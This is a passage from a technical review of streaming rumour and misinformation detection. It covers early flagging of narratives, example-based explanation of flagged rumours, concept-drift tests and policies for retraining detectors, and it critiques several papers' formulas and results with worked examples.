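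Matching posts to news articles and government reports gave reliable labels for about 5% of the stream. Each remaining post's training weight depended on its distance to the nearest reliably labelled post with the same label. Reliably labelled posts had a weight of 1, and the intended weight of the others fell exponentially with distance. For example, a weight that falls to 0.01 at a distance of 0.2 is 0.1 at a distance of 0.1.

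Suprem reports a precision above 90% in 2018, four years after deployment began, without human intervention. Precision doesn't count the disasters the system missed. The reliable labels were also all positive, because the lack of a news report doesn't prove that no landslide happened. The method is harder to apply to new rumours. An official report can confirm a landslide within hours, but a matching fact-check exists only if somebody has checked the claim. And if no reliable label lies near the new group, its weak labels get very little weight.

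### Flagging narratives before they peak

If fact-checkers see a new group early enough, they can start work while it is still spreading. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2026), in *Predicting narrative virality on social media streams for pre-peak misinformation triage*, write that false narratives peak after about 1.5 days, while fact-checks take a median of about 4.5 days to appear. They give these figures as the motivation for their study, not as a result.

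Wack and colleagues found a similar gap on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers had covered only 63 of 135 rumours. Among these, the median first fact-check came four days after the rumour appeared and three days after its peak, by which time 79% of the posts had been published. Almost a third went more than a week without a fact-check. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of 32 about voters being kept from voting. How widely a rumour spread in its first day did not strongly predict whether they covered it. A detector trained on published fact-checks therefore gets examples of new rumours late, and very few examples of some kinds.

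Altoe and colleagues tested their system on 1.52 million tweets from the 2020 US election, which they replayed hour by hour. It works in four stages:

1. A language model turns each post into a vector. Posts with a similarity of at least 0.65 join the same cluster, which represents a narrative.
2. An anomaly detector follows the number of posts and the engagement in each cluster every hour, and flags unusual activity.
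3. A second language model rewrites the posts in a flagged cluster as a short, checkable claim.
4. A statistical model observes the cluster for six hours and predicts how much of its spread is still to come.

The anomaly detector flagged 97.9% of events before their peak, with a median lead of 23 hours. The six hours of observation reduce this lead to about 17 hours. If a narrative peaks 36 hours after it appears, a fact-checker would hear of it at roughly 19 hours. The system can help fact-checkers start sooner, but it doesn't shorten the check itself, so anyone who needs more than 17 hours would still publish after the peak.

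Predicting the spread was harder than detecting the activity. The best ranking of narratives correlated at 0.55 with the true order, and the best estimates explained about a third of the variation in remaining spread. Simple models did better than neural networks built for sequences. The accounts involved and the timing of their posts mattered much more than the content, so the system may underrate a claim that starts with small accounts, such as the tap-water warning that two hundred of them posted.

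The system reduced the 1.52 million tweets to 529 flagged clusters, about one for every 2,900 tweets. Six professional fact-checkers thought its reports suited their work but rated the prediction of spread the least valuable part. The researchers have since built VEREFY, a tool also based on checking a narrative before it goes viral. INESC-ID's *VEREFY project wins António Brandão de Vasconcelos Award at Lab2Market* (2026) contains no results from use of the tool.

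Another approach is to predict when a narrative will move from one platform to another. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) links users across platforms who have engaged with the same narratives, and tests this on 5.7 million posts from the 2024 US election. In an example from USC ISI's *What if we could see disinformation coming*, the system flagged a false claim about Springfield on Telegram on 2 September 2024 and forecast that it would reach X within three days. It appeared there on 5 September and passed 9,000 posts two days later. However, the forecast was made after the events, and one successful example does not show how often such forecasts are wrong.

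*Specious Sites* (2023) tracked 52,036 narratives on unreliable news websites during 2022 and could identify popular false ones months before they peaked. A rumour about a breaking event is much harder to identify early because it leaves much less time.

### New does not mean false

None of these methods tests whether a claim is true. The first reports of a bridge collapse may match no stored example and still be accurate, while an old rumour can match its stored examples perfectly. If 20 new groups appear in a week and three are false, a detector that labels every new group "rumour" is wrong about 17.

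Rapid spread is not a reliable sign of misinformation. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) ranked clusters of posts about COVID-19 and monkeypox by their engagement. In two of its three datasets, some of the most viral clusters were largely factual. In the third, the flagged clusters contained mostly misinformation, so an operator who tested the method only on that dataset might have taken virality as a sign of falsehood.

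The detector should therefore output "no match" for an unmatched post and request a review. This protects honest news about unfamiliar events, but false posts also stay unlabelled until somebody checks them, and reviewers have limited time. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) proposes choosing which claims to check by the harm they could do, immediately and cumulatively. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have used its model in trials since 2024. By that standard, reviewers could check a small new group of posts telling people to stop taking a medicine before a much larger group about a celebrity's divorce.

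## How one system matches new rumours to past ones

The system that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022 takes rumours that a separate detector has flagged and explains each one by showing a moderator similar rumours from the past. It is a useful example because one design has to match new items to stored examples, cache results, replace old examples and respond to drift.

The explanation system works with any kind of detector because it needs only the detector's output, a stream of graphs flagged as rumours. One candidate is the streaming detector by Nguyen, Weidlich and colleagues (2019), which looks for connected anomalies among accounts, posts and links. An operator can retrain or replace the detector without making the explanations obsolete, which is a risk with methods that analyse one particular model. The disadvantage is that the examples show what a rumour resembles, but the detector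 may have flagged it for some other reason.

The stored examples are rumours that the detector flagged, whether or not a fact-checker confirmed the flag, so one false alarm can later support another. The store also has no separate set of accurate reports for comparison. If an accurate report about a contaminated reservoir resembles ten past rumours about tap water and some past accurate reports equally closely, the moderator sees only the rumours.

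### Turning a rumour into a vector

Comparing two graphs directly is slow, because a program has to work out which nodes of one correspond to which nodes of the other. The system therefore converts each rumour into a short vector, which had eight numbers in most of the experiments. A graph neural network does this in several rounds:

1. Every account, post, hashtag and link starts with a vector of its own features, such as an account's number of followers.
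2. Each node sends its neighbours a message computed from its vector. The network uses a different formula for each pair of node types, for example one for accounts and posts and another for links and posts.
3. Each node adds up the messages it receives, then combines the total with its own vector and with the features of its connections, such as the age of a friendship.
4. After the last round, the system averages the node vectors, counting each node once for every connection it has.

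Many networks of this kind keep only the largest values among the messages. Nguyen and colleagues add all the messages instead, because the largest values may all come from one type of node, and keeping only those would discard the information from the other types. The weighting in the last step gives well-connected nodes more influence. If a rumour consists of one post with four retweets, the post gets half the weight in the rumour's vector and each retweet gets an eighth.

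The network learns without labels to give similar vectors to nearby nodes of the same type, and dissimilar ones to unconnected nodes of different types. The similarity of two rumours is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Computing it took a millisecond or less, while two methods that compare the graphs directly took at least ten thousand times as long.

The fast measure is useful only if it agrees with the slow ones. Its correlation was about 0.80 with the size of the largest part that two graphs share, and about −0.95 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other (negative because a larger distance means less similarity). But the pairs in the edit-distance test differed by at most seven deleted edges, so the test shows that nearly identical graphs get similar vectors and is weaker evidence about rumours with less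 in common.

### Similar to the new rumour, different from each other

Ten near-copies of one past rumour would tell a moderator little more than a single copy. The system therefore looks for examples that resemble the new rumour but differ from each other. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with four past rumours and, for simplicity, compare the graphs directly. The new rumour and past rumour 3 have five entities and five relations in common, while two entities and four relations differ. Their similarity is

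(5 + 5) / (5 + 5 + 2 + 4) = 10/16 = 0.625.

Rumour 4 also has a similarity of 0.625, rumour 2 has 0.273 and rumour 1 has 0.238. The system first discards every past rumour whose similarity is below a threshold, γ. With γ = 0.25, rumour 1 drops out. From the rest it chooses at most k examples with the highest utility:

U = 2 × (sum of the examples' similarities to the new rumour) − λ × (sum of their similarities to each other).

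The second sum counts every pair twice, and λ determines how much diversity matters. The table compares two possible pairs for λ = 1. The paper's figures do not follow from its formula because its calculation multiplies the two similarities within each pair instead of adding them.

| Examples | Similarity to the new rumour | Similarity to each other | Utility as printed | Utility by the formula |
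|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours 3 and 4 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Rumours 3 and 2 | 0.625 and 0.273 | 0.467 | 1.58 | 0.86 |

After the correction, the more diverse pair still has a higher utility than the identical pair. But rumour 3 alone has a utility of 1.25, higher than either pair, so with λ = 1 the system should show only one example. No value of λ makes the diverse pair the best choice here. The two identical rumours have the highest utility when λ is below 0.625, and a single example does when λ is above it.

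The paper also sets an upper limit on λ so that adding an example never lowers the utility. With γ = 0.25 and two identical rumours in the set, that limit is at most 0.25. At that value the identical pair scores 2.00 and the diverse pair 1.56, so the moderator would see the same rumour twice. This result depends on rumour 2's low similarity to the new rumour, which is 0.273. If it were 0.5, the diverse pair would be the best choice for any λ between about 0.24 and 1.07. An operator would need to test on real rumours whether the penalty is strong enough to remove duplicates.

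Nguyen and colleagues offer a second score that gives examples a bonus for covering many types of node. This score adds up a separate value for each example, so two identical rumours both receive their full bonus. It therefore rewards variety within an example, but not differences between examples. A third score is the sum of the first two.

### A swap rule that almost never swaps

Finding the best possible set takes too long when there are many past rumours. A greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the rumour that raises the utility most. It always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible utility if adding a rumour never lowers the utility and each rumour adds less as the set grows. However, it needs all the past rumours and has to start again whenever the detector flags a new one.

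The one-pass method stores only k examples. When a new rumour arrives, it replaces a stored one if

U(set after the swap) > β × U(current set),

where β is at least 1. Nguyen and colleagues state that with β = 2 and the score based on node types, the method reaches at least a quarter of the highest possible utility.

With β = 2, though, the rule as printed almost never makes a swap. Suppose the set holds ten examples worth 0.6 each, and a perfect match worth 1 arrives. For simplicity, let the utility be the sum of these values. The swap would raise it from 6.0 to 6.4, but the rule requires more than 12. Even ten perfect matches would total only 10. A perfect match could enter only if the stored examples were worth less than 1/11, or about 0.09, each, so a set that fills early with mediocre matches would keep them.

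Two standard rules for choosing examples from a stream both guarantee at least a quarter of the best possible total. In *Submodular Maximization Meets Streaming* (Chakrabarti and Kale, 2013), a new item must be worth at least a certain multiple of the item it replaces. With a multiple of 2, the newcomer in the example would have to be worth 1.2. In *Online Submodular Maximization with Preemption* (Buchbinder, Feldman and Schwartz, 2015), a swap must raise the total by at least 1/k of its current value, which here means from 6.0 to at least 6.6. Both rules would also refuse the newcomer. They would accept it if the ten examples were worth 0.5 each, whereas the printed rule would accept it only if they were worth 0.09 or less.

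Such margins turn away some items that would improve the set, but a rule that accepts every improvement, however small, can end up with a poor set, as Yang, Fu and Liu explain in *Diversified Top-k Subgraph Querying in a Large Graph*. A margin provably prevents this. In Buchbinder and colleagues' proof, all the items the set has ever held are together worth at most twice the current set. Each refused item could have added at most 2/k of the current set's value, so k refused items could have added at most twice that value. The best possible set is therefore worth at most four times the current one. *Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2024) constructs streams on which the rule that compares the two items comes arbitrarily close to this worst case, so no better guarantee is possible for that rule.

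The printed formula would match Buchbinder and colleagues' rule if β were 1 + 1/k, which is 1.1 for ten examples. A factor of 2 makes sense when it applies to the displaced item, as in Chakrabarti and Kale's rule, so the formula may contain an error. Nguyen and colleagues credit their approach to Jin and colleagues' *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Modular Costs*, but that paper addresses a different problem, in which the set can have any size and each item has a cost.

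The paper asserts the guarantee only for the score based on node types, where it is also of little use. That score adds up a separate value for each example, so simply keeping the k highest-scoring rumours seen so far would give the best possible set in a single pass. The score that penalises similar examples is harder to optimise, and the paper gives no guarantee for it.

### A cache around typical rumours

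An example's value depends on the rumour it has to explain, so the one-pass method works only if that rumour stays the same. Moderators, however, ask about a different rumour each time. Nguyen and colleagues' system therefore groups flagged rumours into clusters and updates the clusters whenever a new rumour arrives. Each cluster has a median, a representative rumour at its centre. The system uses the one-pass method to maintain a set of examples for each median, so it has candidates ready when a moderator asks about a rumour in that cluster.

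These sets remain valid only while the medians stay where they are. Suppose a cached example has a similarity of 0.9 to its median, and the one-pass method has dropped another rumour with a similarity of 0.5. New rumours then move the median towards the dropped one until the two similarities are reversed. The cache now holds the wrong example, and updating its scores can't recover the right one. The system has to recompute the whole set from past rumours, using either the greedy method or a slower swap method that makes several passes over them.

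The operator can recompute only if they have kept those past rumours, and the one-pass method was meant to make keeping them unnecessary. Drift also moves the medians, so the cache is least useful when rumours are changing quickly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend the one-pass method only for stable clusters. In their experiments, every method, including the greedy one, produced an explanation in under a second, so an operator with an archive of a few thousand rumours may not need the cache.

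### Measuring distances to anchor rumours

The system detects changes in rumours by comparing each new one with a fixed set of anchor rumours. It records the distances as a list, for example 0.40 from the first anchor, 0.70 from the second and 0.55 from the third. While the concept is stable, these lists should keep the same distribution. A cumulative-sum test, adapted to lists of numbers, raises an alarm when that distribution shifts, without using any fact-checks.

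Nguyen and colleagues only outline this procedure, but Zambon, Alippi and Livi (2017) describe the same combination in full in *Concept Drift and Anomaly Detection in Graph Streams*. They divide the stream into windows, average the distances in each one, and compute the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the average from a stable reference period. They subtract an allowance from this Mahalanobis distance and add the result to the cumulative sum. They chose the allowance so that the Mahalanobis distance for a stable window exceeds it about a quarter of the time.

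Averaging makes small shifts easier to detect. If the distance to an anchor has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across single rumours, the average over 25 rumours has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A shift from 0.40 to 0.45 would be hard to detect from single rumours, but it is 2.5 standard deviations for the window. Zambon and colleagues set the threshold to allow an average of one false alarm per 200 stable windows, which would be one per 5,000 rumours with windows of this size. As with ADWIN's guarantees, bursts of rumours about one event could cause more false alarms.

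The test can miss a change if there are too few anchors. In the earlier example, each story had a score for new accounts and a score for speed. With anchors at (2, 2) and (8, 2), the test would miss the typical rumour moving from (5, 0) to (5, 4), because its distance from both anchors stays at 3.6. A third anchor at (2, 8) would reveal the move, because the distance to it falls from 8.5 to 5.0.

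Zambon and colleagues keep their anchors fixed and restart the test after an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the cluster medians as anchors, but if the medians keep moving during the test, the measured distances can change even when the rumours haven't. The medians can also shift towards the new rumours and hide a real drift. An operator could avoid both problems by saving a copy of the medians at the start of each test and using that copy as the anchors.

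The test receives only rumours the detector has flagged, and no choice of anchors can change that. If the detector misses a new kind of rumour entirely, the distances stay the same and the test raises no alarm. If the detector catches only some of the new rumours, those are likely to be the ones most like the old kind, so the measured shift will be smaller than the real one.

### New similarities but no new examples

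After an alarm, the system trains the network for a few more rounds on the current social graph, starting from its existing parameters. Nguyen and colleagues report that this is faster than training from scratch. Vectors are comparable only if the same version of the network produced them, so the system must also compute new vectors for the stored rumours, and the operator must keep the graphs of those rumours. The anchor test also needs a new reference period, because updating the network changes the distances even if the rumours stay the same.

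The update changes how the system measures similarity, which helps when it has stored a good match but no longer scores it as similar. For example, if a new type of account has become common, the old network may place rumours involving it too far from otherwise similar ones. More training could raise the similarity of such a pair from 0.2 to 0.6, above the threshold.

Training cannot supply an example that the system has not stored. When the first rumour of a new kind arrives and no past rumour reaches γ, the system returns no examples. For rumours of that kind, the answer stays empty until the detector has flagged others like them and the system has stored those. If each explanation has ten examples, ten such rumours must arrive before all ten examples can be of the right kind. This may take longer when the cache is full, because the swap rule as printed would keep the new rumours out until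 the system recomputes the set.

When the system returns no matches, the moderator learns that the case has no close precedent. Lowering γ would hide this by returning weak matches. An update to the network could accidentally do the same if it raises the similarity scores of old rumours that have little in common with the new one.

An experiment that replayed the rumours as a stream also shows the importance of a well-filled store. On data from the fact-checking site Snopes, the total utility of the explanations increased 16-fold over the first half of the stream. Utility grew slowly at first because there were too few past rumours to choose from. The paper's conclusion presents the increase as an advantage over other techniques, but the experiment compares the system with its own performance at the start, when it had hardly any examples.

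For a rumour without precedents, an explanation has to come from the detector itself. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) presents a method that traces the output of a graph neural network back to individual words or parts of words. Because the method needs no store of past rumours, it could explain even the first rumour of its kind. But it needs access to the detector's internal workings, a requirement that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid. Members of their group also built a companion system for tracking and auditing rumours, which *exRumourLens* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes.

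### How much the updates helped

Nguyen and colleagues tested the response to drift by reordering known rumours so that the similarities between them had either a normal or a skewed distribution. They also varied the arrival rate, with the high rate five to ten times the low one. One version of the system never updated its network, a second updated it at fixed times, and a third updated it after each drift alarm. The table shows the change in F1 compared with the version without updates on the normal stream, averaged over all datasets and ten runs.

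| Stream | Input rate | No updates | Timed updates | Updates after alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | low | baseline | +45% | +68% |
| Normal | high | baseline | +45% | +68% |
| Skewed | low | −23% | +34% | +62% |
| Skewed | high | −23% | +23% | +62% |

Updating after alarms gave the best result in every row, and the input rate did not affect its results. This is probably because the anchor test counts rumours rather than hours, so alarms come sooner when the stream is faster. With timed updates, a faster stream means more rumours arrive between updates, which would explain the drop from 34% to 23% on the skewed stream. If an operator prefers a fixed schedule, these results favour updating after a set number of rumours rather than a set number of days.

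The size of the gains is harder to interpret. F1 cannot exceed 1, so if one version improved on the network without updates by 68%, that network scored at most 0.60, which is weak even for the normal stream. Updates also improved results on that stream by far more than the 23% loss from the skewed order. Some of the improvement may come from additional training, which might have helped even without drift. The paper does not report how many updates each version made, so the version with alarms may have done better because it trained more often, rather than at better moments.

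The F1 scores come from an auxiliary classifier, not from the detector that flags the rumours. Nguyen and colleagues built this classifier to test whether the chosen examples contain useful information. It compares each graph with the examples, seven in this experiment, and gives more weight to the parts of the graph that resemble them. If the examples are informative, the classifier should be better at telling rumours from other graphs. This is a reasonable test of the examples, but moderators may need something different from them, and none took part in the experiments.

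Reordering known rumours also produces mild drift, because the "new" rumours came from the same collections as the old and involved much the same topics, platforms and tactics. Nobody had invented them to get past a detector. The artificial order also removes the natural bursts that could mislead the anchor test. The experiment does not measure how often that test raised false alarms, how late its correct alarms came, or how many moderators' requests would have gone unanswered while a truly new kind of rumour was spreading.

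## When to retrain, and on which data

Retraining costs money and takes staff time, and it can make a detector worse if the new examples are few or wrongly labelled. An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule or when a drift monitor raises an alarm. They can train the new model from scratch or start from the old model's parameters, using either recent examples only or all the examples they have kept.

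### A schedule derived from costs

A simple model, given here as an illustration with invented figures, shows how costs determine a schedule. Assume that retraining removes all avoidable errors and that the extra error rate then grows by r each day, so that it is r × t on day t. If v items arrive each day and each error costs c, the extra errors over an interval of T days cost c·v·r·T²/2. Each retraining costs K, so the average cost per day is

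K/T + c·v·r·T/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = sqrt(2K/(c·v·r)).

For a platform with 100,000 posts a day, a cost of one cent per error (c = $0.01) and $2,000 per retraining, the best interval between retrainings is about 63 days if the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point a day (r = 0.001). Retraining and extra errors then each cost about $32 a day. Retraining twice or half as often raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates are enough. The hardest figure to estimate is c, because nobody knows what a missed rumour costs. At $1 per error, the best interval would be about six days.

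A constant label delay does not change this retraining interval. If the newest labels are two days old, the detector is already two days out of date when each interval starts, which adds the same daily cost under any retraining schedule.

The formula fails when errors jump instead of growing steadily. Suppose a breaking event raises the error rate by 20 percentage points overnight. The extra errors cost $200 a day, or about $6,300 by the next scheduled retraining, which is on average 32 days away. An alarm and an additional retraining within a week would cost about $3,400. But if the event is over in five days, the additional retraining costs more than it saves. Stepanova and Ross's Reddit detector lost most of its accuracy in one sharp drop after about 450 days, so no constant r would have fitted it.

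### Rules that weigh the cost of waiting

Cost-aware rules replace the constant r with a continually updated estimate. An early study, *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), also computed the best schedule in hindsight. No operator could follow that schedule, but researchers can compare practical rules against its cost, which is the lowest possible.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) express the cost of retraining as a ratio, α, which is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every item in a period wrong. In the example above, with periods of one day, α is 2,000/1,000 = 2. They prove that if the error rates of two consecutive models never differ by more than L on the same data, retraining cannot recover its cost over fewer than sqrt(α/L) + 1 periods. With L = 0.001, an operator who plans to replace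 the detector within 45 days should not retrain it at all. The bound is cautious, since under the simple model even a well-timed retraining recovers its cost only if the detector stays in use for more than 89 days.

The UPF rule forecasts error rates from the records of a few earlier models, each tested on later periods. It retrains if a pessimistic estimate of the total future cost is lower with retraining than without. UPF had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, and an older cost-aware rule, CARA, was slightly better on the seventh. On the electricity data, UPF retrained 0.1 times per run on average when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost. At the low cost, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with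 75% for UPF.

In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz (2026) runs a shadow model that keeps learning while the deployed model stays fixed. The "debt" measures how far apart the two models are. Some debt builds up even in a stable stream, because the shadow model keeps learning, so Katz subtracts the amount that is normal for the deployed model's age.

In all 72 simulated settings with drift, retraining whenever the adjusted debt passed a tuned threshold had a lower cost than the best-tuned fixed schedule, by about a third on average. It also did better than a tuned cumulative-sum test in 58 of them, but by only 2.5% on average. A more direct rule, which retrained when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeded the cost of retraining, beat the cumulative-sum test in only six settings. The simulations used a regression with a single input variable, so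 they are weak evidence of how these rules would perform for a rumour detector.

Some operators have a fixed budget instead of a price per retraining. For them, *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running total that rises with every update and falls a little at each time step. The higher the total, the larger the expected gain must be to justify another update. The method estimates this gain from how far the model's loss is above its past minimum and how fast the loss is rising.

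In tests of RCCDA, the timing of updates mattered more when drift was sudden than when it was gradual. With updates allowed in a tenth of the time steps, RCCDA reached 72.8% accuracy on an image dataset with sudden bursts of new material, compared with 65.1% for evenly spaced updates. On a set of handwritten and printed digits that changed in slow waves, RCCDA reached 65.0%, compared with 63.5% for evenly spaced updates.

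### When a fixed schedule beats alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a larger comparison, reached a different result. It covers 3,933 runs with a linear classifier on an artificial stream, network traffic with attacks (LUFlow) and loan defaults (LendingClub). Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model went into use after a delay. Dasari tested every policy on a model that stayed frozen between retrainings and on one that also learned from each item as its label arrived. The table shows average accuracy after abrupt, gradual and recurring drift.

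| Policy | Artificial, frozen | LUFlow, frozen | LendingClub, frozen | Artificial, learning | LUFlow, learning | LendingClub, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 95.7% | 70.2% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% | 77.2% | 96.2% | 71.3% |
| ADWIN alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 96.1% | 70.4% |
| Never retrain | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

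For the frozen model, the schedule outperformed the alarms on all three datasets. On the artificial stream, it led by about nine points under abrupt drift and by 10 to 16 under gradual drift. The alarms did slightly better only under recurring drift, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The alarm policies lost because they used their retraining budgets badly. At the shortest delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift, in response to noise, and none after it. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget. Its false alarms were worse when positives were rare. On a set of card payments of which 3.5% were fraudulent, a rate as low as that of rumours often is, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari left that dataset out of the main experiment.

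Slower deployment raised the error threshold's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. No policy could start a retraining while another was in progress, so the longer delay stopped the threshold from wasting its budget early. But the same restriction can make a schedule skip every other retraining, for example when retraining and deployment take 520 time steps and the schedule calls for a new model every 500.

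Differences in scoring explain much of the conflict with the cost-aware studies. Katz penalizes every retraining, while Dasari measures only accuracy within the budget, so the schedule's useless retrainings before the drift do not count against it. RCCDA's allowance also builds up again over time, so a few early mistakes cannot use it up permanently. Each of Dasari's abrupt streams changed only once, halfway through, so the schedule had several chances to learn the new concept.

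The right half of the table matters more for practice. When the model learned from every item, no retraining policy made a practical difference. But this model was linear and received every label immediately. A rumour detector that gets labels for only 5% of its posts, two days late, has much less to learn from between retrainings.

### How the window shapes the drift

Retraining needs a set of examples, and most drift alarms come from comparing two such sets. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that the drift a monitor finds depends on how the stream is split into windows, and may not match any change in the process that generates the data.

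In a hypothetical stream where people post about different things at weekends, a monitor that compares each day with the day before will detect drift every Saturday and Monday, while one that compares whole weeks will detect none. Both results are correct for the periods compared, but neither is enough to decide whether the detector needs retraining.

Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of a stream of numbers whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the stream is cut in the middle, the older half averages about 2.5 and the newer half about 7.5. A cut at step 90 gives averages of about 4.5 and 9.5, which describe the present well but the past badly. The two averages are about 5 apart wherever the cut falls, which is half the true difference between start and end. An operator could choose the right cut only by already knowing when and how the data changed.

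Drift detection is a yes-or-no classification task, but its alarms usually can't be checked because real streams rarely come with a record of when they drifted. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, reviewed 48 papers on text streams and found only one dataset with labelled drifts, which were changes of sentiment during a football match.

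Researchers often treat higher accuracy after alarms as evidence that a drift monitor works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because frequent retraining can raise accuracy even when the alarms are false, as it did in Lukats and colleagues' tests. An alarm also gives only a time, so it offers little guidance on how to respond.

### Recent data or all of it

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested 22 methods on 11 real streams to see whether drift monitors are worth using. Three of the methods were ordinary random forests, which combine many decision trees and use no drift monitor. One forest trained once, on the first 100 items. Another retrained from scratch at regular intervals, usually every 50 items, using only the items since the last retraining. The third retrained at the same intervals on all the items so far. The table also shows the Adaptive Random Forest (ARF), which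 replaces individual trees when its built-in monitors raise alarms.

| Stream | Trained once | Recent data only | All data | ARF, updated after every item | ARF, updated at intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 62.6% | 81.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% | 81.1% |
| Forest Covertype | 67.3% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 89.4% | 69.7% |
| INSECTS-Abrupt | 55.8% | 69.8% | 63.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| INSECTS-Incremental | 19.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 56.8% |
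| Keystroke | 51.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
| Luxembourg | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| MIRS | 69.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| NOAA Weather | 72.8% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Ozone | 92.3% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Rialto | 14.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Yoga | 60.0% | 62.9% | 79.0% | 68.8% | 67.8% |

On eight of the 11 streams, the forest retrained on all the data was more accurate than the one retrained on only recent data. The difference on Yoga was 16 points. Old examples lowered accuracy on the other three streams, which were the electricity data and both streams of insect wingbeats. On Rialto, retraining raised accuracy from 14.2% to over 80%, and the choice of data made little difference.

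Some of these gaps have little to do with drift. A hundred items are very few for learning Rialto's ten classes, so the forest trained once would have been weak even if nothing had changed. Fifty recent items are few for Yoga, which has 426 features. The experiment did not include a window of a thousand items, which might have been better than either extreme.

Gower-Winter and colleagues separate two effects of a new training window. Moving its end forward adds new examples, and moving its start forward removes old ones. An operator can do either alone. After a virtual drift, the old examples still have correct labels and usually do little harm, but after a real drift they contradict the new ones. For example, if a detector trains on 100 March posts announcing the baby-formula recall, labelled "rumour", and 100 identical June posts, labelled "not rumour", it will score the next such post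 at about 50%.

The comparison with ARF was at first unequal, because ARF could learn from each item immediately while the ordinary forests learned only when retrained. When Gower-Winter and colleagues delayed ARF's learning in the same way, its accuracy fell on every stream, by almost 20 points on Forest Covertype. The better of the two retrained forests then beat ARF on each of the 11 streams. An operator would not know in advance which forest would be better, but the one retrained on all the data beat ARF on eight streams.

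This does not settle whether training from scratch is better than further training, because the forests trained from scratch were retrained very often, whereas Dasari's frozen model was retrained at most 20 times in 10,000 items or more. In both studies, accuracy depended heavily on how soon new labels reached the model.

Monitors also did better in the results than the argument implies. The ordinary forests ranked far above the simpler models that used monitors, but a forest is a stronger model to begin with. Among the Hoeffding trees, all five combinations with a separate monitor had a better median rank than both the same tree without one and a tree reset on a schedule. With Naive Bayes, only two of the five beat the scheduled reset. The choice of model mattered most, as Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude, but a monitor could still help a given model.

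### What alarms are still good for

Frequent retraining is usually harder than it is on these streams, where labels come promptly and a random forest takes little compute to train on a few thousand items. An operator who waits days for a fact-check, or whose detector is a large language model, cannot retrain after every 50 posts. Keeping all the data may not be possible either, since methods for text streams usually have to work with limited memory and, as Garcia and colleagues point out, may store texts only for a limited time.

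Drift alarms can also alert maintainers that a model is out of date. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a monitor developed to do this at the telecoms company Ericsson. Experts there wanted to label as few items as possible, in planned sessions rather than on demand. CDSeer groups recent items into clusters, selects a small sample for labelling (at most about 1% of the window) and applies those labels to similar items. It then trains a second model, the inspector, on the labelled items. An ordinary error monitor counts how often the inspector and the deployed model disagree.

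Unlike the student in STUDD, the inspector is trained on current labels, so CDSeer can detect real drift even when the items look the same. On Ericsson's data, it improved precision by 57.1% over an earlier method and used 99% fewer labels. This is an older result from one company, but teams still need to detect drift. A moderation team that learns on Monday that its detector has become unreliable can send more posts to human reviewers that day, long before a new model is ready.

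Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for drift detection. They want monitors to show where and how a stream has changed, which would also help an operator decide which old examples to keep.

### When the labelling rule itself changes

Sometimes the operator causes the drift and so does not need to detect it. Suppose a platform used to label a health post "rumour" once two fact-checkers had rejected its claim, and now requires only one. The stored posts have not changed, but some of their labels are wrong under the new policy. An error monitor would respond only after the detector had made enough new mistakes, and training on recent posts alone would discard many old ones that only need relabelling.

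Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, uses the known change to correct the old labels. The method needs provenance, which is a record of the conditions that led to each label, and works as follows:

1. Compare the old rule with the new one to find the conditions that differ.
2. Set aside every stored item whose label cannot have changed. If the rule is "A and B" and only B has changed, an item that fails A stays negative whatever the new B is.
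3. Apply the new rule to the remaining items, and send those it cannot decide to a person.
4. Continue training the detector on the corrected items, together with a sample of unchanged ones so that it does not unlearn them.

In the health example, the condition "is about health" has not changed, so the method can set aside every post on another subject. It gives a new label only to the health posts with exactly one rejection.

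Lamaakal tested the method on simulated payments, census records, network traffic and a citation network, using rules constructed for the tests. The table shows averages over five kinds of rule change.

| Method | Accuracy | Stored items processed again | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| ADWIN alarm, then retrain | 87.6% | 28.4% | 441 s |
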